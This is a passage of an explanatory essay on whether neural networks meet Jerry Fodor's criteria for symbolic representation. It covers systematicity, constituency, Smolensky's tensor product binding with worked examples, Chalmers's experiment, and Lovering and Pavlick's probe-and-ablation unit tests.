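# Testing neural networks against Fodor's criteria for symbolic representation

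## What does Fodor require of a symbolic representation?

Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) was an American philosopher of mind who spent much of his career defending the language of thought hypothesis, which holds that people think in an inner language that philosophers often call Mentalese. Mentalese has words and rules (a syntax) for combining them into sentences, and both the words and the sentences have meanings. It is not English or any other spoken language; Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, compare it to the machine language of a computer. William of Ockham worked out a version of the idea around 1323, but the modern version began with Fodor's 1975 book *The Language of Thought*.

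The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives an example of such thinking. Suppose Mentalese has a word for whales and a word for mammals, which combine into the inner sentence WHALES ARE MAMMALS (capitals are the usual way to name concepts and thoughts). To believe that whales are mammals is to have that sentence in the mind in a way that lets it affect reasoning and action. A person who also has MOBY DICK IS A WHALE can then produce MOBY DICK IS A MAMMAL. Thinking is a chain of such events, each causing the next.

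This picture is appealing because it explains how a physical object could reason. A brain or a computer can respond only to the physical properties of its states, and meaning does not seem to be one of them. But some good inferences depend only on form. For example, one can infer P from any sentence of the form "P and Q", whatever P and Q mean. A machine that responds to the form of its symbols can therefore take steps that also make sense given what the symbols mean.

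Fodor's criteria mainly concern symbols rather than the rules for handling them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected in the 1970s that a chess program may reliably bring its queen out early even though nothing in the program amounts to the sentence "get the queen out early". Fodor replied that rules may be implicit in how a system works, and that only the items used in the reasoning, such as the positions on the board, must be explicit. A neural network therefore does not fail Fodor's criteria just because it lacks a written-out grammar.

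### The basic terms

A *type* is a kind of symbol, and a *token* is one particular occurrence of it. The sentence "the dog chased the cat" contains two tokens of one type, the word "the". Similarly, the concept RABBIT is a type, and each time someone thinks of rabbits there is a new token of it. A *tokening* is the event in which a system produces a token. A walker who hears a rustle in a hedge and thinks "rabbit" has tokened RABBIT, even if a blackbird made the noise. A person can also token a concept when the thing it refers to is absent. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, point out that someone who thinks "if it were raining" is thinking about rain when there is none.

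In language modelling, "token" instead means a word, or a piece of a word, that a model takes in, here called an *input token*. A model that receives the input token "rabbit" may or may not then token the concept RABBIT internally, which has to be tested by experiment.

A *constituent* is a symbol that is part of a larger symbol and contributes its meaning to it. In Porot and Mandelbaum's example, "the candidate from Trenton has a toupee", "the candidate from Trenton" and "has a toupee" are constituents, but "Trenton has" is not, although the two words are adjacent. For Fodor, constituents are literally parts of the whole, so anyone who tokens BROWN COW thereby tokens BROWN and COW. BROWN COW is a *composite concept*, and a concept without constituents is *atomic*. Removing the word "red" from "a red dog" leaves "a dog", but in a picture of a red dog, the same patch shows both the colour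 and the dog.

*Compositionality* means that the meanings of the parts and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole. Someone who knows what "brown" and "cow" mean can work out what "brown cow" means and infer that a brown cow is a cow. The idiom "kick the bucket" is an exception, because its meaning doesn't follow from the meanings of "kick" and "bucket".

*Systematicity* means that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. A person who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, though Fodor doesn't claim that anyone who believes one must believe the other. *Productivity* is the capacity to produce and understand an unlimited number of new combinations from a finite stock of parts. For example, a child can follow each longer version of "The House That Jack Built" without having learned it separately, and the grammar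 sets no limit on the rhyme's length.

### The argument of 1988

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used these notions to argue against connectionism, which models the mind with neural networks. These are networks of simple units, each of which adds up the signals it receives and passes a signal on. Training adjusts the strength, or weight, of the connections between units. Interest in neural networks was reviving at the time, and some advocates hoped they would replace symbol-based theories of the mind.

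Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed with the connectionists that the mind has inner states with meanings, but disagreed about how those states relate to one another. They illustrated this with two toy machines that both infer A from "A and B". The first, which they called Classical, writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The second is a network in which one node is labeled "A and B" and another "A", and activity in the first node causes activity in the second. The expression on the Classical machine's tape has a token of A as a real part, and the machine's rule works on that part. The network's "A and B" node has no parts with meanings of their own. Its label has parts, but the label belongs only to the engineer's diagram, and renaming every node would not change how the network runs.

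A Classical system's symbols must have constituents, and its operations must depend on how those constituents are arranged. Fodor and Pylyshyn do not count a system as Classical if it contains structured expressions but its operations do not depend on that structure.

The argument begins with the observation that people who understand "John loves the girl" in their native language also understand "the girl loves John". A tourist who learns from a phrase book, by contrast, can memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. If understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, then the ability to think one thought must also come with the ability to think related ones.

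Constituent structure would explain this. If both thoughts consist of the same parts, put together by the same operations, then a mind that can think one can also think the other. This explanation also assumes that a part contributes (nearly) the same meaning wherever it occurs. Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate this with the inference that if turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion follows only if "slower than" picks out the same relation each time. Similar relations are not enough. If the relations only had to be transitive (linking a to c whenever they link a to b and b to c), then "turtles are slower than Ferraris" would also follow from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are furrier than Ferraris", which is an absurd inference.

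Reasoning shows the same pattern. People who can infer from "John and Mary went to the store" that John went to the store can also infer it from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store." An operation that applies to anything of the form "P and Q and so on" covers both cases.

In a network of atomic nodes, nothing links the ability to represent John's loving the girl with the ability to represent the girl's loving John. An engineer could as easily include one node as both. Fodor and Pylyshyn grant that a connectionist could stipulate that every network with the first node also has the second. But they ask for a mechanism that makes the two abilities occur together in minds, and the only one they know of is a system of symbols with constituents.

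Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that a connectionist network is inadequate as a model of the mind if it has no symbols with constituents. They argue that a network with such symbols implements a symbol system, much as the circuits of an ordinary computer implement a program, so the symbolic theory remains the right description of the thinking. They accept that networks can do this, and say outright that one can build a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) out of connectionist units.

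The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* classes the systematicity argument as an inference to the best explanation, so the argument's force depends on the lack of a good rival. Fodor returned to two rivals ten years later. The first is that minds learn to be systematic from the world. He answered that the world is much less systematic than thought, since John's loving Mary does not make it even likely that she loves him back. The second, which he attributes to Dennett, is that minds become systematic by learning a language. Fodor asked how a mind that could not think that Mary loves John would ever learn a sentence with that meaning. This second reply looks less secure now, because language models start from random weights and acquire a great deal of systematic behaviour from text alone. Fodor could still say that training must have built a symbol system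 inside them, but that claim would need evidence about their internal workings. Connectionists also attacked the premise that networks lack constituents, arguing that a pattern of activity spread over many units might contain them in some less literal sense.

Earlier arguments for mental symbols relied on productivity. If a person can think an unlimited number of thoughts with a finite brain, some of those thoughts must be built out of parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn also saw a special difficulty for networks here. One can give a Turing machine more tape without changing its program, but adding units to a network changes the connections and so produces a different machine. Since nobody has ever had an unlimited number of thoughts, the premise is about what people could do with unlimited memory and time, and a connectionist can reject it. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, the leading connectionists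 of the day, did so. They pointed to sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which most readers can't follow even though they contain only two embeddings. Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited memory and noted that other repeating structures, such as "the house that Jack built", are easy. They were still willing to leave the matter open, because systematicity gave them "the same conclusion, but from a weaker premise", one that requires no idealisation and can be checked against what ordinary speakers understand.

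An experiment can expose a failure of systematicity with a few dozen pairs of sentences, but no finite number of successes can prove an unlimited capacity. Porot and Mandelbaum agree that systematicity is the less vulnerable of the two arguments, but they note that the evidence for it comes from language and introspection, which tell us little about infants and animals. Fodor and Pylyshyn bet that an animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

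### Five conditions on concepts

The 1988 paper is mostly about whole thoughts. A decade later Fodor (1998), in *Concepts*, asked what the parts must be like. A concept, in his usage, is roughly a word of Mentalese together with what it stands for. He laid down five conditions:

1. Concepts are particular things in the mind, and they act as causes and effects of other mental events.
2. Concepts apply to things in the world. CAT applies to cats, and someone who takes a cat for a meatloaf has applied MEATLOAF wrongly.
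3. Concepts are the constituents of thoughts and, very often, of one another, and a composite symbol inherits its content from its constituents.
4. People learn quite a lot of their concepts.
5. Concepts are public: many people can and do share them.

Fodor thought that anyone who explains the mind by inner symbols ought to accept all five conditions. The book also defends a much more contentious thesis, that the concepts behind ordinary words such as "doorknob" have no internal structure, but one can accept the conditions without accepting that thesis.

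The first condition excludes a view still popular among philosophers, that having the concept CAT is just being able to recognise cats and draw sensible conclusions about them. Fodor holds that those abilities come from having a certain item in the mind. So correct behaviour is not enough to show that a system has a concept in his sense, because something inside the system must produce that behaviour.

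Fodor's second condition separates what a concept applies to from how well its owner can recognise those things. A concept must apply to cats to be the concept CAT, but failing to recognise a particular cat, however well lit, does not prove that a person lacks the concept. So a network that mislabels a blurred photograph has made a mistake, but it may still have the concept. The third condition, by contrast, is stricter than it may seem. If a composite concept gets its content from its parts, then a part's content can only be what it contributes to every composite in which it occurs, so BROWN must contribute the same thing to BROWN COW as to BROWN SHOE.

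The fourth condition is the least demanding, since someone who already has BROWN and COW can learn BROWN COW by combining them. Fodor adds that any theory of this kind must treat primitive concepts, those not built from others, as innate. The number of primitive concepts has long been disputed.

The fifth condition is that different people can share a concept, which means that each has tokens of the same type. Fodor insists that he and Aristotle both have FOOD and that he and Einstein both have TRIANGLE, however much they differ in other ways. Many cognitive scientists would say instead that people's concepts are merely similar, but Fodor thinks this is circular. Suppose that you and I agree on nearly everything about George Washington, except that you believe he wore false teeth and I do not. Our concepts of him are then similar because we share most of our beliefs about him. If those shared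 beliefs are literally the same, the explanation still relies on sameness of content, and if they are only similar, it explains similarity by more similarity.

A neural network encodes an input as a long list of numbers, and the lists for two pictures of rabbits, or for "rabbit" in two sentences, will hardly ever match exactly. This condition does not require them to. Fodor says that the standard for sorting tokens into types must not be so strict that almost every token gets its own type, and he allows that what makes something a token of TIGER may be what it is disposed to do. But he does not think it is enough for two lists to be close together, because something has to determine that both count as RABBIT.

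More recent defenders of the hypothesis ask for less than Fodor did. Porot and Mandelbaum describe it as a working hypothesis, one of several about how minds encode information, and allow that a mind may use maps and images alongside sentences. They list six features that tend to occur together in a language of thought, including discrete constituents, logical operators such as NOT, and the independence of fillers from roles. A *filler* is an element of a structure, and its *role* is the position it occupies. In "Abdel drove Louise", Abdel fills the role of agent, and the same symbol still represents him in "Louise drove Abdel". A system may lack one or two of the six features and still qualify, so mixed results would count less against a network by this standard than by Fodor's.

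### Looking inside a network

Modern networks arrange their units in *layers*. Each layer receives numbers from earlier ones, transforms them and passes the results on. The *representation* of an input at some layer is the list of numbers, or vector, that the units of that layer hold while the network processes the input. (Philosophers use "representation" more broadly, for anything in the mind that has a meaning.)

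A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off these vectors, for instance whether the shapes in a picture form a row or a ring. If the probe succeeds on new pictures, the vectors carry information about the layout. This does not show that the network uses the information, and both Fodor's first condition and the second Classical requirement are about use. To test for use, researchers need an *intervention*, in which they change a representation and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. *Ablation* is an intervention that removes the information about one concept. If "row" is part of what a made-up word such as "dax" means, a network that has lost the information about rows should no longer be able to pick out daxes, but it should do as well as before with words unrelated to layout.

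None of this was of much use to the debate in 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn could assume that networks would normally have gaps in their abilities. Today's networks write fluent prose, solve logic problems and produce working computer code, all of which require combining familiar parts in new ways. Researchers can also record and alter every number inside such a network, which nobody can do with a human brain. Good performance does not settle the dispute, because Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted from the start that a network might implement a symbol system. But Lovering and Pavlick observe that Fodor and Pylyshyn never said how to tell whether a given network does.

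## Can a vector have constituents?

A network's representation of a sentence is a list of numbers, and no part of the list looks like a word. Before testing a network for constituents, a researcher has to decide what would count as one. Fodor and his critics argued about this through the 1990s, and their answers require different experiments.

### Present parts and recoverable parts

Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin set a strict condition for constituency in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990). One expression is a Classical constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened" (quoted in Aydede, *Language of Thought*, 1997). Written English meets this condition, because nobody can write "brown cow" without writing "brown".

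In the same year the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished two ways of combining symbols. In *concatenative* composition the parts are physically present in the whole, like the words in a written sentence. In *functional* composition one procedure turns the parts into a whole and another recovers the parts, but the whole need not contain them.

Aydede's example of functional composition is the code that the logician Kurt Gödel used to turn formulas into numbers. A simplified version works for sentences. Let "cats" be 1, "chase" 2 and "dogs" 3. To encode a three-word sentence, raise 2 to the power of the first word's number, 3 to the power of the second word's and 5 to the power of the third's, and multiply the results. "Cats chase dogs" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5³, or 2,250, and "dogs chase cats" becomes 2³ × 3² × 5¹, or 360. A number breaks down into primes in only one way, so anyone who factorises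 360 gets back the three words in order. But 360 does not contain the words. (It does contain the digit 3, the code for "dogs", but only by coincidence.)

Van Gelder held that Classical theorists must insist on concatenation. If he is right, a network that combines symbols functionally could have structured thoughts without having a language of thought. Aydede replies that the language of thought hypothesis never needed concatenation. A notation for a system of logic, he argues, must give different formulas different symbols and allow a mechanical procedure to recover a formula's parts and the way they combine. Both ordinary written formulas and Gödel numbers meet these requirements. Fodor and Pylyshyn required symbols with constituents and operations that depend on how the constituents are arranged. In Aydede's view, any system with both has a language of thought, however it stores the parts.

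This is a good argument about storage, but Fodor and McLaughlin were more worried about causation. They doubted that a part could affect anything if it was not there. That worry is easier to judge with a definite proposal for how a network might store a sentence.

### The binding problem

The simplest proposal is to give each concept a vector and add the vectors. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that most methods for analysing representations fit this proposal. In their example, "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), so "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5).

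Addition ignores order, however. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same three words, so they get the same sum, although they mean different things. The same goes for 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, or for "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P". A network has to record which element occupies which position, as well as which elements are present, and cognitive scientists call this the *binding problem*.

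One could instead give every pairing of word and role its own vector, so that cats-as-subject and cats-as-object have unrelated vectors. This would distinguish the two sentences, but 1,000 words and 10 roles would require 10,000 vectors. It would also bring back the atomic nodes that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized, since nothing would connect cats as subject with cats as object.

Another solution is to give each position its own group of units. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English, did this. It took seven letters at a time as input, using seven groups of units, each with one unit for every letter of the alphabet. This preserved the order of the letters, but an "a" in the second group and an "a" in the fifth activated different units, so what the network learned about one did not automatically carry over to the other.

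Fodor and Pylyshyn mostly discussed networks in which each concept has one fixed node. They thought that spreading a node over many units would change nothing important. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objects that if their argument covered every spread-out representation, it would also cover a network that implements a Turing machine. Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that such a network can handle structured symbols, so there must be at least some patterns of activity to which the argument doesn't apply. Chalmers thinks it doesn't apply to them because the representation of a concept can change with its position in a structure.

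### Tensor product representations

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky worked out a general way of doing this, partly as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gives every filler a vector and every role a vector too. He binds a filler to its role by taking their *tensor product*, which contains every product of a number from the filler vector with a number from the role vector. One can write it as a grid, or matrix, with a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role. The representation of a whole structure is the sum of these products:

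s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

Here s is the representation of the structure, each f is a filler, the r beside it is its role, and ⊗ is the tensor product.

Suppose that cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1), subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1), and that we leave out the verb. In "cats chase dogs", cats ⊗ subject has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and dogs ⊗ object has rows (0, 0) and (1, −1). Their sum has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). In "dogs chase cats", dogs ⊗ subject has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), and cats ⊗ object has rows (1, −1) and (0, 0). Their sum has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), so the two sentences have different representations.

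*Unbinding* recovers the filler of a role. In this example, one multiplies the matrix by the role vector, which means multiplying each number in a row by the matching number in the role vector and adding up the results for that row. For "cats chase dogs" and the subject role, the top row gives 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 and the bottom row gives 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0. The result is (2, 0), twice the vector for cats.

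| Sentence | Matrix rows | Multiplied by subject | Multiplied by object |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (2, 0) = 2 × cats | (0, 2) = 2 × dogs |
| dogs chase cats | (1, −1) and (1, 1) | (0, 2) = 2 × dogs | (2, 0) = 2 × cats |

Dividing by 2, the squared length of each role vector, gives the original fillers.

This shortcut works because the two role vectors are at right angles. If subject were (1, 0) and object (1, 1), "cats chase dogs" would have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and multiplying by the subject vector would give (1, 1), a mixture of cats and dogs. Multiplying by (1, −1) instead would cancel the object and return (1, 0), the vector for cats. Smolensky proves that every role has such an unbinding vector, which recovers the filler exactly, when each role has a single filler and the role vectors in the structure are *linearly independent*, meaning that none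 of them is a weighted sum of the others.

Only two role vectors with two numbers each can be linearly independent, so adding the verb would require longer vectors. A network can exceed this limit if some error is acceptable. Smolensky calculates that when role vectors with N numbers point in random directions, the expected interference between two roles is proportional to 1/√N. Interference grows as bindings are added, and it becomes as strong as the correct filler at a number of bindings roughly proportional to √N. A network of fixed size can therefore hold longer structures, but less accurately.

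A completed structure can also be a filler. To represent "John loves Mary", one can bind "loves" and "Mary" to their roles, add the products, bind the sum to the predicate role, and then add the product of "John" and the subject role. The whole sentence can then fill the role of first half in a longer sentence, "John loves Mary and Mike hates John".

This nesting is necessary as well as convenient. If a network adds the matrices for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", it gets a matrix whose rows are both (2, 0). It would get the same matrix by adding "cats chase cats" and "dogs chase dogs", because both pairs of sentences contain the same four bindings. The binding problem returns whenever a network has to hold several sentences at once, unless it also binds each sentence to its own role.

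### Can such constituents cause anything?

Fodor and McLaughlin objected that Smolensky had confused having a structure with representing one. The number 360 can represent a sentence without being made of words, and they thought the same was true of a tensor product. In the worked example, no unit or group of units is in the state (1, 0) when the network represents "cats chase dogs", so no token of "cats" is present. They concluded that the constituents "aren't 'there'" and that it would be a miracle if the vector's effects depended on them.

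This is partly right, because the four numbers do not determine how the matrix divides into parts. The rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) can come from cats as subject and dogs as object, but also from a filler (1, 1) in a role (1, 0) and a filler (1, −1) in a role (0, 1). Something outside the matrix has to make the division into cats and dogs the right one.

The rest of the network can respond to individual constituents. Suppose that a later unit halves each number in the top row and adds the results. Whatever the object is, the unit gets 1 if cats are the subject, as in "cats chase dogs", and 0 if dogs are, as in "dogs chase cats". It therefore responds to one constituent in one role, by ordinary arithmetic. Aydede notes that Fodor and McLaughlin offer little argument for their claim beyond asking how else an effect could depend on constituents, and this unit is an example of another way it could.

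The strict condition also separates networks that behave the same way. If subject were (1, 0) and object (0, 1), the matrix for "cats chase dogs" would have the vector for cats as its left column and the vector for dogs as its right column. Each word would then have its own units, as in NETtalk, so the parts would be literally present. Smolensky points out that networks with localised and spread-out codes behave equivalently, with a few qualifications, if each unit's activity is a weighted sum of its neighbours' activity. It would be strange if only one of two such networks had constituents. The equivalence does not hold for networks with nonlinear units, which include practically all modern ones. Even in linear networks, damage to a few units has different effects and learning may go differently. A defender of Fodor could reply that a theory of the mind's structure should capture exactly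 these differences.

In his own reply, Smolensky proposes that a network should process the small features that make up the pattern, with many units working in parallel, rather than apply symbolic rules one after another to the parts of a sentence. The units and connections cause the network's behaviour, but the information they process often has a useful symbolic description. He thinks researchers should take such descriptions seriously, though he holds that they only approximate what the network does.

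Treating symbols as descriptions of what the units do explains how structure can matter without a separate token for each part. But if the units do all the causing, the symbols are not concepts in Fodor's sense, because his first condition on concepts is that they are causes. One could answer that temperature also causes things, even though molecules do all the moving. That defence works only if changing a constituent reliably changes what the network does, which has to be tested by experiment.

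The philosophers did not settle the matter. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reports that no major defender of the Classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had a non-Classical explanation of systematicity. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), Fodor still maintained that Smolensky's solution did not work. In *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, Guarini used Smolensky's model to argue that connectionists can explain systematicity without implementing a Classical system.

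### Chalmers's experiment

Fodor and McLaughlin could still reply that the unit detecting cats as the subject unpacks the vector, producing a token of the constituent that later processes can use. Chalmers accepts that if a network always had to unpack a representation before doing anything with it, it would only be implementing Classical symbol processing.

The worked example shows that unpacking is not always necessary. Changing the sign of both numbers in the right-hand column turns "cats chase dogs" into "dogs chase cats". This change turns the subject vector (1, 1) into the object vector (1, −1) and vice versa, so it swaps the two roles for any pair of fillers. No step produces the vector for cats or the vector for dogs.

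I chose the numbers to make the operation easy, and a network would have to find one for itself.

 In 1990 Chalmers tested whether a trained network could do so with compressed sentences.

Chalmers used five names and five verbs to make 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and 125 passive ones, such as "Michael is loved by John". To compress them, he trained a recursive auto-associative memory, a kind of network that Jordan Pollack had designed, to reproduce its input as its output. The network had 39 input units, 13 middle units and 39 output units. Each word was a pattern over 13 units, so three words filled the input. The activity of the middle units became a compressed code for all three words, which the second half of the network could decode. For the passive sentences, the network first compressed phrases such as "by John" and then used the results as inputs for another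 round.

Chalmers then trained a second network, with 13 units in each of its three layers, to turn the code for an active sentence directly into the code for its passive. He trained it on 75 randomly chosen pairs and tested it on the other 50. When he decoded the outputs, all 50 were correct, and the network did equally well at turning passives into actives. Memorising the training pairs would not have given it answers for the new sentences, so it must have learned something about their structure.

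This is good evidence against the claim that a process can respond to structure only if the constituents are explicitly present in its input. It is weaker evidence about how far such abilities extend:

- The sentences were new to the second network but not to the first, which had learned to compress all 250. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* notes that Chalmers's compressor generalised poorly when he trained it on only a sample of the sentences. The paper blames his choice of codes for the words, and reports perfect generalisation with better ones.
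- With 75 of the 125 sentences in training, a typical name was the subject of about 15 of them and the object of about 15. The network almost certainly never had to handle a name in a position where it had not seen that name before.
- Chalmers says himself that the experiment is not a model of how people learn, since nobody needs to hear more than half of all possible sentences to learn the passive.

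It is also unclear what happened in the second network's middle layer. Chalmers did not give the network the decoder, and he concludes that it never had to extract the constituents. But he reports no analysis of the layer's 13 units in his 1993 account, and they might have held the names separately. The experiment shows that the input need not contain explicit constituents, but it does not rule out that some appeared during processing.

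Fodor and McLaughlin answered models of this kind by repeating the 1988 demand for a mechanism. They said that systematicity is a law about minds, and that a network that merely happens to be systematic does not explain it. Smolensky, they argued, could use the same materials to build a network that can represent *a*'s relation to *b* if and only if it can represent the last of the Mohicans. Chalmers replied that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody concludes from this that human systematicity is an accident. He argued that the relevant question is whether normal development reliably produces the right wiring. He admitted that connectionists had no account of this, because psychologists understood development poorly.

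Researchers can now study the question by training many artificial networks and looking at what they have in common. McCoy and colleagues, for example, fit tensor products to networks that were not designed to use them. If the same result recurred across networks, systematicity would seem much less likely to depend on a lucky choice of wiring, though this would not prove a law about minds.

### What to look for in a network

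If functional constituents count, a network has to pass two tests. The first, recovery, requires that a researcher be able to get each filler back with a procedure that works on combinations not used to fit it. Otherwise the procedure may have memorised which vector goes with which sentence.

The second test is an intervention. In the worked example, adding (dogs − cats) ⊗ subject to the matrix for "cats chase dogs" replaces cats with dogs as the subject. The resulting matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 0) and represents "dogs chase dogs". If later layers use the subject, the network should now behave as though dogs were doing the chasing, and its answers about who is being chased should stay the same. If nothing changes, the information was present but later layers did not use it. If the answers about the object also change, the researcher has not isolated a constituent.

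Aydede's definition of concatenation suggests a test for classical constituents. Whenever a complex symbol occurs, it must have, for each of its parts, some physical feature that meets the standard for being a token of that part. A researcher would have to set that standard in advance, for instance as the pattern of activity that the network produces for "cats" alone. The pattern would then have to appear in every representation of a sentence about cats, whether the cats are the subject or the object, and later processing would have to respond to it. One clear exception would refute the claim that the pattern is a classical constituent.

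Whether a vector has constituents depends heavily on what counts as a constituent. If a token of "cats" must have units of its own, a NETtalk-style code can pass, but the tensor products in the worked example fail. If a constituent can be any feature that a later unit could read off with fixed weights, those tensor products pass too, and there is little difference left between Classical and functional constituents. Fodor and McLaughlin write of parts being "there", but that does not settle which features of a network can count as parts.

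Most of today's language models keep a separate vector for each input token, so the words of a sentence start out side by side. Engineers designed the models this way, and finding separate vectors at the input does not show that a later representation of BROWN COW contains BROWN and COW.

Classical constituents would also be recoverable and affect behaviour. A network therefore needs recoverable parts that affect its behaviour to pass on either view, but having them may not be enough to meet Fodor and McLaughlin's condition.

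## How can the criteria be written as tests of a network?

Lovering and Pavlick, computer scientists at Brown University, made the most direct attempt to turn Fodor's conditions into tests that a network can pass or fail. They borrowed the idea of a *unit test*, which in software engineering is a short automatic check that one part of a program gives the right result. For example, a programmer who has written a sorting function might check that it turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. The same check works for any sorting method because it depends only on the result.

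The image networks in their 2022 study are old by now, so the scores below don't show what current models can do. The specification does not depend on those networks, so researchers could apply it to newer ones.

### Function rather than storage

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished several levels of explanation. The *computational level* covers what a system does and why, and lower levels cover how it does it. Lovering and Pavlick hold that whether a system has symbolic concepts is a question for the computational level. In their view, the system can store either explicit symbols or vectors, as long as it does what a system with symbols would do.

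Fodor and Pylyshyn concede that a network can implement a symbol system. A researcher who searched the numbers in such a network for word-like items and found none would therefore have learned very little.

Fodor meant his symbols to be real causes inside the mind, which sounds like a claim about how the mind works. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) uses Marr's levels to argue instead that symbolic systems describe the abstract problems that minds solve, while neural networks describe how minds solve them. If that is right, a system could do everything a symbol system does without having any symbols.

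Lovering and Pavlick partly avoid this problem because three of their four tests examine or alter the network's representation instead of relying on behaviour alone. Pavlick (2022), in *Implementing Symbols and Rules with Neural Networks*, explains why behaviour is not enough. Suppose a network has learned from blue squares and red circles, and then correctly labels a blue circle. Its training data may have included blue circles too, which is hard to rule out because the training data of large models are often unavailable or too big to check. Or the new picture's vector may simply lie between the vectors of familiar pictures, as two lies between one and three without being composed of them. A network can also have the right concepts and still fail the test, for instance because it processes images poorly.

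Psychologists have long had the same difficulty with animals. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which an animal sees two matching shapes and has to choose another matching pair over a mismatched one. Researchers used to take success as evidence that the animal understood "same" and "different", but later experiments showed that some animals were responding only to how varied the items in a set were.

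### Four functions and four tests

The specification describes a system by four functions:

- `encode` takes a picture and returns the network's representation of it.
- `predict` takes a representation and returns a word, such as "dax".
- `has_concept` takes a representation and a concept, and returns true if the representation encodes that concept.
- `ablate` takes a representation and a concept, and returns the representation with that concept removed.

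A network needs only `encode` and `predict` to label pictures. Researchers add the other two to find out how the representation is organised. They also need an answer key, which gives the correct word for every picture and the constituents of every word. The constituents of "dax" are HORIZONTAL, OVAL and SMOOTH, so a dax is a horizontal row of ovals with clean edges.

| Fodor's condition | Test | What a system must do to pass |
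|---|---|---|
| Concepts apply to things in the world, and people share them (conditions 2 and 5) | `is_grounded` | `predict` returns the correct word for each picture |
| Concepts are constituents of thoughts and of one another (condition 3) | `is_token_of_type` | `has_concept` finds every constituent of the correct word, using the same procedure in every combination |
| Condition 3 again | `is_modular` | After `ablate` removes one constituent, `has_concept` no longer finds it but still finds the others |
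| Concepts are causes and effects (condition 1) | `is_causal` | After `ablate` removes one constituent, `predict` can only guess at that part of the answer but does as well as before on the rest |
| People learn many of their concepts (condition 4) | none | |

Lovering and Pavlick left out the fourth condition because hardly anyone disputes that modern networks learn. They also left parts of the third for future work. They describe passing the four tests as necessary but not sufficient for meeting Fodor's criteria.

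A system would pass all four tests automatically if it had one node for each layout, shape and stroke, and one for each word. In such a system, the nodes for HORIZONTAL, OVAL and SMOOTH all feed into the node for "dax". Every horizontal picture activates the same HORIZONTAL node, and deleting that node leaves OVAL intact but removes part of the input to "dax". Lovering and Pavlick conclude that a network that passes all four tests has implemented something functionally equivalent to this system.

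Merging the second and fifth conditions weakens both. Fodor required people who share a concept to have tokens of the same type, whereas `is_grounded` only checks that a network uses words as an ideal human would. Philosophers often point out that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to the same animals but express different concepts. Two systems could likewise apply the same words to every picture but have different concepts.

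The grounding test also measures the network's answers, although Fodor's condition concerns its concepts. Lovering and Pavlick defend this substitution using the `is_causal` test. They argue that if the answers depend on the right features of the picture, and the internal concepts produce the answers, then those concepts must depend on the right features too. This argument is reasonable, but it applies only to a network that passes both tests. All five of their networks failed `is_causal`, so their good grounding scores show that the answers were grounded, but not that the concepts were.

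People can also token a concept when the thing is absent. The specification covers this only indirectly, by changing the internal state while the picture stays the same. Lovering and Pavlick call this a first step. None of the tests requires a network to token the concept of an oval without a picture as input.

### The pictures, networks and probes

Lovering and Pavlick generated pictures of simple shapes and gave them 18 invented names, including "dax", "blick", "slup" and "wug". Each name stands for a conjunction of three properties:

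- a layout: horizontal, vertical or ring
- a shape: rectangle, oval or polygon
- a stroke: clean or fuzzy edges

So there are eight atomic concepts and 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 composite ones. "Dax", "slup" and "surp" all refer to ovals with clean edges, each in a different layout. "Blick" refers to rectangles with clean edges in the same layout as "dax". The training set had 1,000 pictures of each class.

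Five networks served as `encode`. One was a residual network, a common design for image recognition in which signals can skip layers. It had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Two more came from CLIP, a project that trained networks to match pictures with captions. These were another residual network and a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and processes them together. The last two, which started from random weights, were a third residual network and a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture.

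Lovering and Pavlick used the three pretrained networks as they were, and trained the other two to classify the invented pictures. For `predict` and `has_concept`, they trained linear probes, which multiply each number in the representation by a weight and add up the results. For `ablate`, they used an existing method that finds a direction along which a linear classifier can tell concepts apart, and removes each vector's component in that direction.

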